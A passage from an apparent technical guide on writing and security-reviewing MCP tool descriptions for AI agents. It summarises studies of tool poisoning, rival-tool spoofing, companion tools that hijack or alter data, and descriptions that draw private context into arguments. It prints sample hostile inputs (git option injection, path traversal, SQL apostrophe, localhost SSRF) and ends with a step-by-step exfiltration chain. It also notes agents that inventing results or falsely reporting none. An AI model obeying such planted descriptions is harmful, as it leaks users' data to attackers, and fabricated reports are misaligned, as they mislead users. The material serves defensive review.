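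Many descriptions explain what a tool is for but not when to avoid it. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that models averaged 0.93 tool calls on questions simple enough to need none. An explicit exclusion at least gives the model a reason not to call the tool. Guo, Dong and colleagues trained a model to improve descriptions in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026). One original description was only "Get Walk Score", which is a rating of how walkable an address is. The rewritten version includes an instruction not to use the tool for real-time traffic data or historical trends.

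Guo and colleagues also show that an agent can enter the wrong value when a description leaves a parameter unexplained. One tool looks up the year a scientific work appeared. When asked about Newton's law of universal gravitation, an agent entered the name of the law as the title. Once the revised description specified the "full title", the agent entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Newton published the law.

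Finally, a description may not match the code, perhaps because a programmer changed the code without updating the description, or described a feature and never built it. Shi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers with their code. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one. When people checked 400 of the verdicts by hand, 13 were wrong. The most common mismatch, 35.4% of the total, was a description of something the code does not do. One trading tool is described as asking the user to confirm each order, but its code submits the order directly. Another is described as converting a "local PDF file", but it uploads the file to an outside service. A further 2,170 tools had no description.

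Mismatches of this kind are the most serious defect because a false description can lead even a careful model to rely on a safeguard that doesn't exist. A vague description usually leads only to a wrong answer or a wasted call. The table shows how an author might repair a mismatch and two milder defects.

| Defect | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prose does not match the code | Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database. | Runs any SQL statement on the salaries database and saves the changes immediately. It can alter or delete salary records. |
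| Unexplained parameters | Either use `period` or use start and end. | Give `start_date` and `end_date` in the form yyyy-mm-dd. |
| Overlapping tools | Finds order information. | Returns the delivery status of open orders. For past orders, use `search_orders`. |

Shi and colleagues found the salaries description on a real server, whose code runs any SQL it receives. The rewritten description is invented. It doesn't make the tool safer, but it shows the model and the reviewer what the tool can do. The date example comes from a share-price tool that Hasan and colleagues discuss. The original description didn't explain how to specify start and end dates, so an agent that was asked about events "around last March" fetched several years of prices. With two clearly named date fields, the agent fetched only the period it needed.

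### Two surveys of description quality

Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 servers, 23 of them official and 80 maintained by volunteers. From Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources of advice, they derived six things to look for in a tool's description: its purpose, guidance on when and how to use the tool, limitations, explanations of the parameters, sufficient length, and examples. Three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B) scored each description from 1 to 5 on all six. An average below 3 on any of them counted as a "smell", a programmers' term for a sign of poor design. For example, the `airbnb_search` tool scored 3, 2 and 3 for purpose, an average of about 2.7, so its purpose counted as unclear.

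By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect, and 56% did not make their purpose clear. Official servers did not do significantly better than the others in statistical terms.

Wang and colleagues covered far more servers, 10,831 from five public platforms, and compared each description with the tool's code. GPT-4o mini listed the problems in each pair and sorted them into categories, adding a new category when nothing existing fitted. The researchers then organised the results into 18 defect types under four headings: accuracy, functionality (whether the purpose and the occasion for using the tool are clear), completeness and conciseness. The two surveys overlap only partly, and the closest matches are these:

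| Problem | Hasan and colleagues, share of tools | Wang and colleagues, cases (relative to 10,831 servers) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear purpose or function | 56.0% | 3,572 (33%) |
| No guidance on when to use the tool | 89.3% | 2,972 (27%) |
| Limits missing or unclear | 89.8% | 1,137 (10%) |
| Parameters unexplained | 84.3% | 1,285 (12%) |
| Parameters explained wrongly | Not scored | 3,449 (32%) |
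| Return value not described | Not scored separately | 3,093 (29%) |
| Side effects missing | Not scored separately | 773 (7%) |
| Irrelevant detail | Not scored | 2,904 (27%) |
| Examples missing or poor | 77.9% | Not scored |
| Tool name repeated elsewhere | Not scored | 7,894 (73%) |

The columns differ mainly because the studies scored descriptions differently. Hasan and colleagues measured each description against an ideal, so a tool with a clear purpose but no examples still counts as defective. Wang and colleagues counted a problem only when their model identified one in a particular pair. The 97.1% figure therefore means that few descriptions meet a demanding standard, not that nearly all of them mislead a model. The most common problem in the larger survey, repeated names, is not a fault in the prose and matters only when a host connects to two servers that share a tool name.

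### What fuller descriptions gain and cost

To test whether the defects matter in practice, Hasan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to rewrite the tool descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 202 tools and 231 tasks in six areas, including finance, web searching and navigation. They also ran tools to collect real examples and errors for the new descriptions. Four models then attempted the tasks.

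| Model | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Average steps, original | Average steps, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.18% | 29.44% | 5.24 | 8.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.91% | 25.97% | 7.78 | 14.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.68% | 25.25% | 7.33 | 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.58% | 21.21% | 9.46 | 6.97 |

Success rates rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, and the number of steps rose by a median of 67.46%. Each step is another round of work for the model, so the extra success takes more time and money. Some of the additional work was useful even when the task failed. In one navigation task, Qwen3-Next took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of the 11 checks on its answer instead of 8.

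Qwen3-Next is also the only model in the table that took fewer steps overall with the new descriptions. Its context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, was too small for the full descriptions, so it received only the purpose, guidelines and limitations. Its gain was just below the median. This is only one model, but the result suggests that the shorter descriptions brought most of the benefit without the extra steps.

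Success rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and area and fell in 4. Judging by the percentages, three of the falls and three of the gains amount to a single task each. The largest fall was GLM-4.5's in web searching, from 15 of 55 tasks to 10. The new descriptions may not have caused that fall, because Hasan and colleagues took the original scores for every model except Qwen3-Next from the benchmark's published results, which were produced with a different search server from the one they used.

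Further runs with only parts of the rewritten text showed that the best parts to include depend on the task. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 40% of the time with the original descriptions, 57.5% with the full rewrite, and 67.5% with only the purpose and guidelines. The useful guidance was specific, such as an instruction to set the end date one day later than the last day wanted. The limitations section for the same tool included the comment that a contradiction "requires disambiguation", which a model cannot act on. On navigation tasks, however, the full rewrite succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 20% for the purpose and guidelines alone. Leaving out the examples made no statistically significant difference in any of the five combinations tested.

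Guo and colleagues found that rewriting descriptions helped more when choosing a tool was harder. GPT-4.1 completed 44.6% of requests that needed several steps, 11.1 points more than with the original descriptions, and the rewrites also helped when the agent had more than 150 tools to choose from. On another benchmark, the newer Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 1.4 points. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but stronger models may benefit less from rewritten descriptions. All four models in Hasan and colleagues' experiment date from 2025.

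### Why more selections are not always better

Wang and colleagues measured tool selection rather than task success. They first varied one quality of the descriptions at a time across ten types of server, with 100 requests for each type. Clearly stating what a tool does and when to use it raised the selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy raised it from 7.1% to 15.9%, completeness from 8.4% to 14.3%, and conciseness only from 9.1% to 10.6%. A clear statement of function mattered most when the request was vague, such as "Read file."

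They then assembled ten groups of five real servers, in which all five did the same job, and corrected the description of one server in each group. GPT-4o mini chose the corrected server 72% of the time, ranging from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems.

The comparison figure of 20% is the rate expected if the model chose evenly among five servers. It does not measure how often the model chose the same server before the correction, and Li, Qiao and Gao's experiments show that choices between equivalent tools are often far from even. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, both sorted the defects and chose the servers, so other models might respond less strongly. The direction of the result is still credible, because Li, Qiao and Gao found a similar preference for fuller descriptions in most of their comparisons with newer models.

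A more basic limit is that all five servers in each group could do the job, so the experiment could not show whether a better description leads to a better choice. For a developer whose server competes with others, 72% is a success. But the organisation running the agent wants a tool to receive the requests it is meant to handle and no others, particularly if the tool is powerful.

Models do not reliably choose the narrower tool on their own. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task had six tools that could complete it, three of which had more privilege than the task needed. The researchers removed wording that made either kind look better. Six of the models still used an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of tasks before trying every narrower one, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.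 Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose an over-privileged tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrower tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

If the shop's maintenance tool is described well and its order-status tool poorly, the agent could use the maintenance tool for customers' questions, even though that tool can do the most damage. The author should first improve the description of the narrower order-status tool, and then add to the maintenance tool's description that it is not for requests the order-status tool can handle. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that showing each tool's privilege worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. Both measures are advisory, so the tool's credentials still have to limit the damage.

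### A procedure for writing a description

The author needs the tool's code and the descriptions of every other tool that the agent will have. A suitable order of work is:

1. State the purpose in one sentence, with what the tool does, what it acts on and what it returns. Take this from the code, not from the plan for the code, and leave out words of praise such as "advanced" and "safe".
2. Add the limits that could change the model's choice, such as the period the data covers or the largest number of results. Leave out any limit that is too vague to act on.
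3. List the exclusions. For each neighbouring tool, find a request that could plausibly go to either one, decide where it belongs, and write that into both descriptions.
4. Disclose the side effects: anything the tool changes, stores, sends elsewhere or charges for, and whether someone can undo it.
5. Explain each parameter in its own field description. Give the meaning, the format and, if the value comes from another tool, the name of that tool.

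For a tool named `cancel_order`, the result might be:

> Cancels one of the current customer's orders, refunds their card immediately, and returns the amount refunded. It works only until the parcel leaves the warehouse. For goods that have arrived, use `start_return` instead. Nobody can reverse the cancellation.
>
> `order_number`: the eight-digit number that `get_order_status` returns, not the product code.

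The author should then cut anything that would not affect whether or how the model calls the tool. Examples are reasonable to cut first, since they contributed little in Hasan and colleagues' tests. If a model drafts the text, a person should check every statement against the code, because the model's guesses can be plausible but wrong. Guo and colleagues' system, for example, inferred the permitted values for the Walk Score tool from its schema alone. Whoever changes the code later should update the description in the same change.

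Selection tests can reveal a failed description before release, and the agent's logs can reveal it afterwards. The signs differ according to the defect:

| Sign | Likely fault in the description |
|---|---|
| The model answers without a tool, or reports that it cannot help, although a suitable tool exists | The purpose is unclear or uses words that users do not |
| The tool receives requests that belong to another tool | An exclusion is missing, or the claims are too broad |
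| The choice changes when the order of the list changes | Nothing separates two overlapping tools |
| The model picks the right tool but retries with different formats, or fetches far more data than it needs | The parameters are unexplained |
| The agent tells users about a confirmation step or a result that never appears | The prose does not match the code |
| The number of steps rises after a rewrite, but the number of completed tasks does not | The description is too long, or its guidance is too vague |

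## Checking descriptions written by third parties

A hostile publisher may write a clear, well-organised description to get the model to call a tool even when it does not suit the request, or to hand over data the tool does not need. A well-written description is therefore no evidence that its publisher is honest, and reviewers should read definitions from outside the organisation more suspiciously than the organisation's own.

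The security company Invariant Labs named tool poisoning in *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, a little over four months after Anthropic introduced MCP. In its demonstration, a tool's description contained instructions that the model could read but the user could not see. Downes (2025), in a summary also titled *MCP Security Notification*, reports that Invariant's page showed how a local tool server could extract private keys and send them to an attacker's email address. Willison warned that if an agent uses several servers, a malicious one can override or intercept calls to a trusted one. In *mcp tool poisoning* (2025), an Invariant researcher argued that descriptions deserve the same scrutiny as untrusted code.

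Some current models resist instructions this blunt. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in July 2026, using 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and also OpenAI's interface alone. The attacks succeeded in 2,113 combinations, or 22.9% of those that produced a result. In 255 of these successes, the researchers' test server received the secret they had planted. Most of the others ended with a call to the attacker's tool, which in this test only recorded the request.

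The attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 12.4% against GPT-5.5 and 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro. The low figures may partly reflect training on similar attacks, because the scenarios came from published work. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

None of the frameworks inspects descriptions before passing them to the model. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about such weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of LangChain, a popular framework, replied that their library should pass information on unchanged. Microsoft replied that its documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted. An organisation that uses third-party servers therefore has to review the descriptions itself.

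Other research has looked at subtler descriptions, which are meant to make the model choose the tool over competing tools, call it before or after another tool, or put private information into one of its arguments.

### Being chosen over rivals

*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) compares how often models call a tool and a copy of it with an edited description when both are available. Adding one assertive sentence brought the copy more than seven times as many calls as the original, and a combination of edits brought more than eleven times as many. These figures come from GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Numerical claims and extra length made GPT-4.1 more likely to choose the edited copy but had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

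A reviewer can easily spot extravagant praise or a command to choose the tool. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) tested subtler descriptions, which they optimised by computer to attract the same requests as an honest tool and designed to read just as naturally. When an agent had 10 tools, including the honest one and its rival, it chose the rival about 88% of the time. With 20 tools, it did so 80% of the time. They developed the descriptions with Llama 3.3 70B, but GPT-5 chose the rivals even more often, in at least 90% of the 10-tool tests.

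Participants in a user study could not pick out these descriptions either. They ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The honest description averaged 4.03 and the optimised one 4.00, while descriptions with a conspicuous tag or command averaged below 2.7.

A publisher could combine such a description with code that does the advertised job and also something harmful. The wording may then tell a reviewer little, so the reviewer has to rely on the code and what the organisation knows about the publisher. If an approved tool already does the job, the reviewer can also reject the new one, because it only gives the model a choice it does not need.

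### Being inserted before or after another tool

A malicious tool can operate alongside a legitimate one if the model can be led to call both. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) studied tools whose descriptions offer to prepare another tool's input or check its output. For example, LangChain's YouTube search tool expects a comma-separated list of the search words and the number of videos. The researchers wrote a companion tool that offers to build this list. Agents called the companion first, which let it record or replace the search words. Another companion offered to validate financial data but raised the share prices in the data by 10%.

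The researchers then automatically generated companions for 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, another framework, and tried each companion in five tasks with an agent running GPT-4o. The agent called the companion at least once for 50 of the tools. Companions obtained data in 48 cases and altered it in 45.

One success in five tasks is a low threshold, but the typical companion did much better. Among the 50 tools, the median companion designed to run before its target succeeded in all five tasks. For companions designed to run afterwards, the median was three tasks in LangChain and four in LlamaIndex. The researchers tailored each companion to its target, so a malicious tool written for general use might do worse.

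Four existing defences did little to prevent data theft. Companion tools that ran before their target obtained data in 49% of attempts without a defence and in 50% to 59% with one. Li and colleagues explain that these defences check for instructions or results that do not fit the task, whereas a companion tool appears to do useful work.

A more capable model is not necessarily safer here. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o called companions before their targets in 75% of attempts, compared with 26% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout, which often got the tools' order wrong. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 25 types of attack, reports a similar pattern with newer models. One type uses a poisoned description to make the model call an unnecessary tool first. It succeeded in 40% of trials with Claude Opus 4.7 and 80% with GPT-5.5, but in none with two models of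 about 3 billion parameters. Each figure comes from only 15 trials.

### Drawing private context into an argument

A tool server cannot normally read the conversation, so a publisher who wants the conversation's contents has to get the model to write them into an argument. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent looks for the airport nearest to a place the user has named. The publisher of a companion tool says it validates the place, and uses the description of its `location` field to request the user's current physical address as well. An agent that knows the address from earlier in the conversation may include it.

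Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this attack more systematically in *ContextLeak*. They trained a language model to write tool names and descriptions that make an agent call a tool and pass on private context. They tested these names and descriptions on simulated users, each with a few legitimate tools. The table shows how often the agent called the malicious tool for each attacker goal.

| Model running the agent | The user's request | Conversation history | List of installed tools |
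|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, also used to develop the attack | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 67% | 85% |

Once an agent called the tool, it usually passed on nearly all of the user's request and the conversation history. On a scale where 1 means identical text, GPT-5.1's arguments scored 0.95 against the request and 0.91 against the history.

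The rate was lower in a test with a real product. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 20 tools available, called the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases. The researchers had not used that model to develop the attack. A 22% rate would still be serious for a tool that an agent could call many times a day.

Training models to resist injected instructions did not solve the problem. Two versions of Llama 3 8B trained this way called the malicious tool for 8% to 10% of users when the attacker was trying to obtain the user's request, compared with 43% for the ordinary version. But they also wrote worse arguments for legitimate tools. Even the ordinary version picked the correct tool only 18% of the time, so this result has little bearing on current models.

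This attack gives the reviewer more evidence than a well-disguised rival does, because some part of the definition has to lead the model to include the data. The request may look like a reasonable condition for an accurate result, so the useful test is whether the function needs the data at all.

### What each field achieves on its own

A tool definition has several places where an attacker could put misleading text. Lee, Chang and colleagues compared them in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (June 2026). WebMCP is a protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to a visitor's agent. The researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a script on the page, such as an advertising component, and used it to add a malicious tool. They changed one or two parts of the tool's definition at a time. The table shows how often each model called the malicious tool.

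| Misleading part of the definition | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and a neutral name | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Description | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Read-only annotation | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Input schema | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Description and annotation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Description and input schema | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The table does not fully isolate the effect of any field, because the neutral tool was named `diagnostic_probe` and all the others were named `audit_logger`, which sounds like a routine business step. The new name was evidently not enough to make GPT-5.4 or Claude call the tool, since they never called the version that combined it with a misleading schema. For Gemini, the name may account for part of every result. All the percentages are multiples of 20, so each may come from as few as five runs.

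Lee and colleagues also ran a wider test with four tasks: searching for articles, reporting sales, checking out from an online shop and updating a driver. A description that told the agent to call the tool before another step succeeded in 78% of runs with GPT-5.4, 38% with Claude and 62% with Gemini. The read-only annotation succeeded in only 10%, 8% and 0% of runs, respectively. An annotation can evidently influence a model in some settings, but the 87% average from the smaller experiment does not reliably show how often this happens.

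The evidence on names is less clear. In the wider test, a tool with a plausible business name scored 55% with GPT-5.4, 50% with Claude and 12% with Gemini. The researchers attribute this to the name alone, but their example of the tool's description also included a warning that reports might display incorrectly without the tool. A tool with a neutral name and a neutral description scored 0% on every model.

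The description is the most dependable route across these models, but reviewers who check only the description would miss the schema text that worked every time on Gemini. An organisation may also change its model after approving a tool, and a field that the old model ignored could influence the new one.

The researchers also tried a defence that restricted which argument fields a third-party tool could receive. The agent still called the malicious tools in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. If a reviewer misses a misleading description, restricting these fields can still prevent a leak.

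### Why annotations need a trusted server

The MCP specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. For example, the annotation `readOnlyHint: true` marks a tool as one that changes nothing. A host might run tools marked read-only immediately and ask the user to confirm the others. But the publisher writes the annotation, and the protocol doesn't check it against the code. A publisher could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and such a host would run it without asking the user.

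Some hosts may also pass annotations to the model, which gives a publisher another place to put misleading text. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks through annotations succeeded in 24.3% of cases, close to the 27.2% for their main group of poisoned definitions.

An organisation should trust a server when it has its own grounds for doing so, for example because its staff run the server or have checked the code of that exact version. A well-known name or a high place in a directory is not enough. For other servers, the host can act on annotations that would make it more careful but should ignore any that would make it less so. If an unknown publisher marks a tool as destructive, for example, the host can ask for confirmation, which does little harm even if the annotation is wrong.

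### A procedure for the reviewer

The reviewer needs the definitions, the server's code if the publisher makes it available, and a list of the tools the agent already has.

1. **Collect the definitions from the running server.** Send the same `tools/list` request that the host sends, and read the raw reply. A directory's web page may show only a summary. Li and colleagues also point out that a tool can load its description from a remote server when it runs, in which case the text in the code is not what the model reads.
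2. **Read every text field the model will see.** This includes the name, the description and, inside the schema, the description of each field at every level, along with any listed values, defaults and examples. Include annotations if the host passes them on. Get a translation of anything in a language the reviewer cannot read.
3. **Mark every sentence about another tool.** A sentence such as "For past orders, use `search_orders`" sends requests elsewhere and is usually harmless. A sentence that makes this tool a step before or after another one brings in extra calls. Check it against the other tool's own documentation. The YouTube search tool does need a comma-separated list, but a model can write one without help.
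4. **Question claims of priority or authority.** Some of Lee and colleagues' test descriptions presented a tool as compulsory under a compliance policy. An outside publisher does not set the organisation's rules, so the reviewer can ask whoever is responsible whether the rule exists.
5. **Compare each argument field with what the function needs.** Suppose the shop wants a third-party tool that checks delivery addresses. It needs an address. If its schema also contains an `options` object with a `notes` field for the customer's earlier messages, the reviewer should find out what the code does with them. Without a good answer, the field should go, or the tool should.
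6. **Compare the prose with the code.** Honest descriptions often fail this comparison too, so a mismatch alone does not prove bad intent. The reviewer should follow each argument through the code and note where it ends up, especially if the code sends it over the network.

If the publisher runs the server and keeps its code private, the last step is impossible. The reviewer should then assume that the publisher can keep everything the agent sends, and approve the tool only if that would be acceptable.

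If the code is sound and only the wording is pushy, the organisation can replace the publisher's description with its own. The code comparison has to come first, because new wording does not help against hostile code.

### How well automatic checks do

Scanners can check far more definitions than people can, and they work well on crude attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that looks for instruction patterns, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios (44%) and flagged 9 of 125 descriptions from ordinary public servers (7.2%). The pattern check alone accounted for all 20 rejections. The scenarios the scanner missed either put the hostile text outside the description or did not phrase it as a recognisable command.

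Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that legitimately named a neighbouring tool, for example in an instruction to use `read_text_file` instead. An organisation that automatically rejects every flagged description would therefore reject some that follow good practice.

Scanners do much worse on descriptions that read naturally:

| Study | Descriptions tested | Checks | Share detected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
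|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 45 scenarios with various attacks | One pattern scanner | 44% | 7.2% |
| Dai and colleagues | Descriptions with a conspicuous tag | Three MCP scanners | 100% | Not reported |
| Dai and colleagues | Natural-sounding descriptions of rival tools | The same three and two detectors that use language models | 0% to 4.25% | Not reported |
| Jia and colleagues | Natural-sounding descriptions that draw out context | Four detectors | 0% to 3% | 0% to 2% |

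One of the detectors that Jia and colleagues tested was designed for MCP and uses a language model to judge each description. It found none of the 200 malicious tools when the attacker's goal was to obtain the user's request. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner that applies fixed text rules to definitions, and concluded that the scanner could not replace a trained detector.

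Birhan and colleagues measured how much scanning reduces successful attacks, rather than how many bad descriptions a scanner detects. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a guard that read each tool's schema when the server registered the tool, and each result before it reached the agent's model. If the guard flagged a schema, the system removed the tool. They ran eight types of attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3. The guard reduced the average attack success rate from 80.6% to 53.8%, and to 41.2% when it also read the user's request.

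The average hides large differences between attacks. These are the mean success rates across the four models, without scanning and with the guard reading schemas and results:

| Attack | No scanning | Schemas and results scanned |
|---|---|---|
| The schema does not match the code | 85% | 0% |
| The server changes its list of tools after connecting | 85% | 15% |
| The agent reveals its internal tools | 95% | 35% |
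| A description redirects or alters the user's values | 55% | 50% |
| A look-alike tool imitates a real one | 60% | 60% |
| A description demands an unnecessary earlier call | 75% | 75% |
| A look-alike server imitates a real one | 90% | 95% |
| An attacker redirects the network connection | 100% | 100% |

The guard made almost no difference to the attacks most relevant to a description review. It did not reduce unnecessary earlier calls at all, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that companion tools look useful. Even the 0% for mismatched schemas calls for caution, because a guard that read only the user's request, not the schema, also reduced that attack to 0%. The wording of the test tasks may have revealed the attack.

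Each figure in the table represents only 20 runs. The benchmark does not show how often the guard would block harmless tools or what a careful human reviewer with access to the code would have caught.

A scanner is still worth running first, because it takes little effort and finds the crudest attacks before anybody spends time on them. The reviewer should read each flagged sentence in context before rejecting the tool. If the scanner finds nothing, the definition still needs the full review, since people in Dai and colleagues' study ranked the descriptions that scanners miss as no more suspicious than honest text.

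## Finding argument fields that accept too much

An argument field is loose if its schema accepts values that the tool's job never requires. For each field, the reviewer works out the worst value the schema accepts and what the server would do with it. This requires reading the server's code as well as the schema, because the code shows where the value goes.

A loose schema is usually still valid, so a program that only checks whether schemas are well formed will pass a field that accepts any text. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen, locally installed servers. The 195 that started had 2,766 tools, none with a serious schema error.

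Ordinary web services also set few limits on their parameters. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API documents. Only 15.2% had any limit that the audit counted, 7.5% had an enumeration, and 1.1% had numeric limits. The 1.1% is a share of all parameters, including text fields, to which numeric limits don't apply. The audit did not count a field's type as a limit, so even a true-or-false field could count as unrestricted. The documents are not MCP definitions, but developers often build tool servers on top of such services.

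### What the known vulnerabilities have in common

The most direct evidence on loose fields in MCP servers comes from a survey in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, July 2026). This is a different paper from Shi, Zhang and colleagues' comparison of descriptions with code. One part of the survey covers the wording of tool definitions, and the other covers disclosed vulnerabilities.

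For the first part, the researchers took 100 popular servers from GitHub and collected the definitions of their 1,856 tools. They sorted the text into four levels:

| What the text contains | Tool descriptions | Parameter descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 1 (0.05%) | 180 (9.70%) |
| Only the basic function | 1,210 (65.19%) | 209 (11.26%) |
| Limits on use, such as input requirements | 515 (27.75%) | 1,433 (77.21%) |
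| Security restrictions or warnings about misuse | 130 (7.00%) | 34 (1.83%) |

Only 1.83% of the parameter descriptions were security-aware, so a reviewer can rarely expect to find a warning about a dangerous field in the definition. Fields without such descriptions are not necessarily dangerous. A field that accepts only celsius or fahrenheit needs no warning, and some of the 180 tools with no parameter text may take no arguments.

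For the second part, the researchers collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers. They searched GitHub and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of software flaws, up to February 2026.

| Type of vulnerability | Cases | What the attacker's input reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 | A command that the server runs |
| Path traversal | 9 | The path of a file |
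| Server-side request forgery | 3 | An address that the server fetches |
| Code injection | 2 | Program code |
| SQL injection | 2 | A database query |
| Unauthorised access | 6 | Other causes |
| DNS rebinding (a web page reaches a private server) | 4 | Other causes |

The server passed untrusted input to a sensitive operation in 43 of the 53 vulnerabilities (81.13%), which make up the first five types in the table. Of all 53, 40 arose when a tool was called and 13 while the host was registering tools.

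The survey covers only reported flaws, so it cannot show what share of servers have one. Command injection may be over-represented because it is fairly easy to demonstrate. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, reached a similar result, attributing 18 of 24 vulnerabilities (75%) in servers, clients and development kits to insufficient checks on input. Both teams used public records up to the same month, so their samples probably overlap.

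Shi and colleagues report that the average fix changed about 204 lines of code and came 37 days after disclosure. Of 41 fixes they examined, 4 left the flaw exploitable. They propose a defence called SpellSmith, which adds warnings to the tool descriptions instead of changing the server's code.

### Free text that reaches a sensitive operation

A free-text field is dangerous when the server uses the text to build an instruction for another program, but harmless if the server only stores or displays it. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes servers that insert model-written values directly into SQL queries or into functions that run commands or code.

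In the examples below, the first line shows how the schema declares a field, and the second shows a call that the schema accepts. The first example simplifies a flaw that He and colleagues describe in `mcp-server-git`, Anthropic's official server for the version-control program Git:

```json
"branch": { "type": "string" }
{ "branch": "--output=report.txt" }
```

The tool compares two versions of a project, and its author expects the name of a branch, which is a separate line of development. But Git treats text that begins with hyphens as an option. This option makes Git save the comparison in `report.txt`, so a tool meant to show differences overwrites whatever that file contained. An instruction hidden in a code comment could lead the model to write such a value. Anthropic fixed this flaw in version 2025.12.17. If a server passes the text through a shell, which interprets typed commands,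 the value can also add a second command.

A file path can lead outside the folder that the tool is for:

```json
"file": { "type": "string" }
{ "file": "../staff/salaries.xlsx" }
```

In a path, two dots mean the folder above. If the tool looks for invoices in a folder named `invoices`, this value directs it to the neighboring staff folder. The model might supply such a value without an attacker's involvement, because the file's name appeared in an earlier listing and seemed relevant. Shen and colleagues point out that some servers check for the dots but overlook symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that lead to a file somewhere else.

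In a database query, even an honest value can reveal the problem:

```json
"surname": { "type": "string" }
{ "surname": "O'Brien" }
```

SQL puts text between single quotation marks. If the server builds its query by joining pieces of text, the apostrophe in O'Brien ends the name early, and the database parses the remaining letters as SQL, which probably causes an error. A hostile value could instead add a valid condition that makes the query return every customer instead of one. A tool with a narrow purpose and a single `surname` field can therefore give almost as much access to the database as `execute_sql`.

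Free text can also cause mistakes when the server recognises only certain words. Li and colleagues tested a people-search service whose `department` field accepted any string but produced results only for particular terms. At least eighteen terms worked, but the description gave only one example, "executive". Twelve models made 88 attempts to search for a different department, and every attempt failed. The service reported no error and returned an empty list, as it would if nobody matched.

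The researchers then let agents continue to a final answer. Ninety-four runs ended with an empty list. In 41% of these, the agent wrongly reported that there were no such people, and in 12% it invented a figure. In 11 runs the agent tried a different word before answering, but none of those words worked. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, whose platform they used to reach the services, so an independent repeat would be useful. The audit of public API documents did not depend on that platform.

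### A web address in the Markdownify server

Markdownify is a tool server that converts web pages, PDFs and other files to Markdown, a simple text format. One of its tools, `webpage-to-markdown`, has the description "Convert a webpage to markdown" and a single required field:

```json
"url": { "type": "string", "description": "URL of the webpage to convert" }
{ "url": "http://localhost:8080/admin" }
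```

The name `localhost` refers to the machine that the server runs on. Because the server fetches the page, it can open addresses that an outsider cannot reach, such as an administration page on that machine or elsewhere on the company's network. Making a server open such addresses is called server-side request forgery. *Exposed by Design* (2026) adds that a server in a cloud data centre may also be able to reach the provider's metadata service, which can return login credentials.

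The security company Snyk disclosed the flaw, now recorded as CVE-2025-5276, in May 2025. GCVE (2025), a database of software vulnerabilities, rates it 7.4 out of 10, which counts as high, and lists two more Markdownify tools with the same problem, one for Bing searches and one for YouTube pages. The code checked only that the address was not empty.

Snyk's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) includes a demonstration that combines this field with another Markdownify tool:

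1. A user asks the agent to convert a web page. The page contains hidden text addressed to the model.
2. The text instructs the model to read a private file on the server's machine, using the tool that opens Markdown files.
3. It then instructs the model to call `webpage-to-markdown` again, with an address on the attacker's website and the file's contents added to the end.
4. The server requests that address. The attacker can now read the contents in the website's log.

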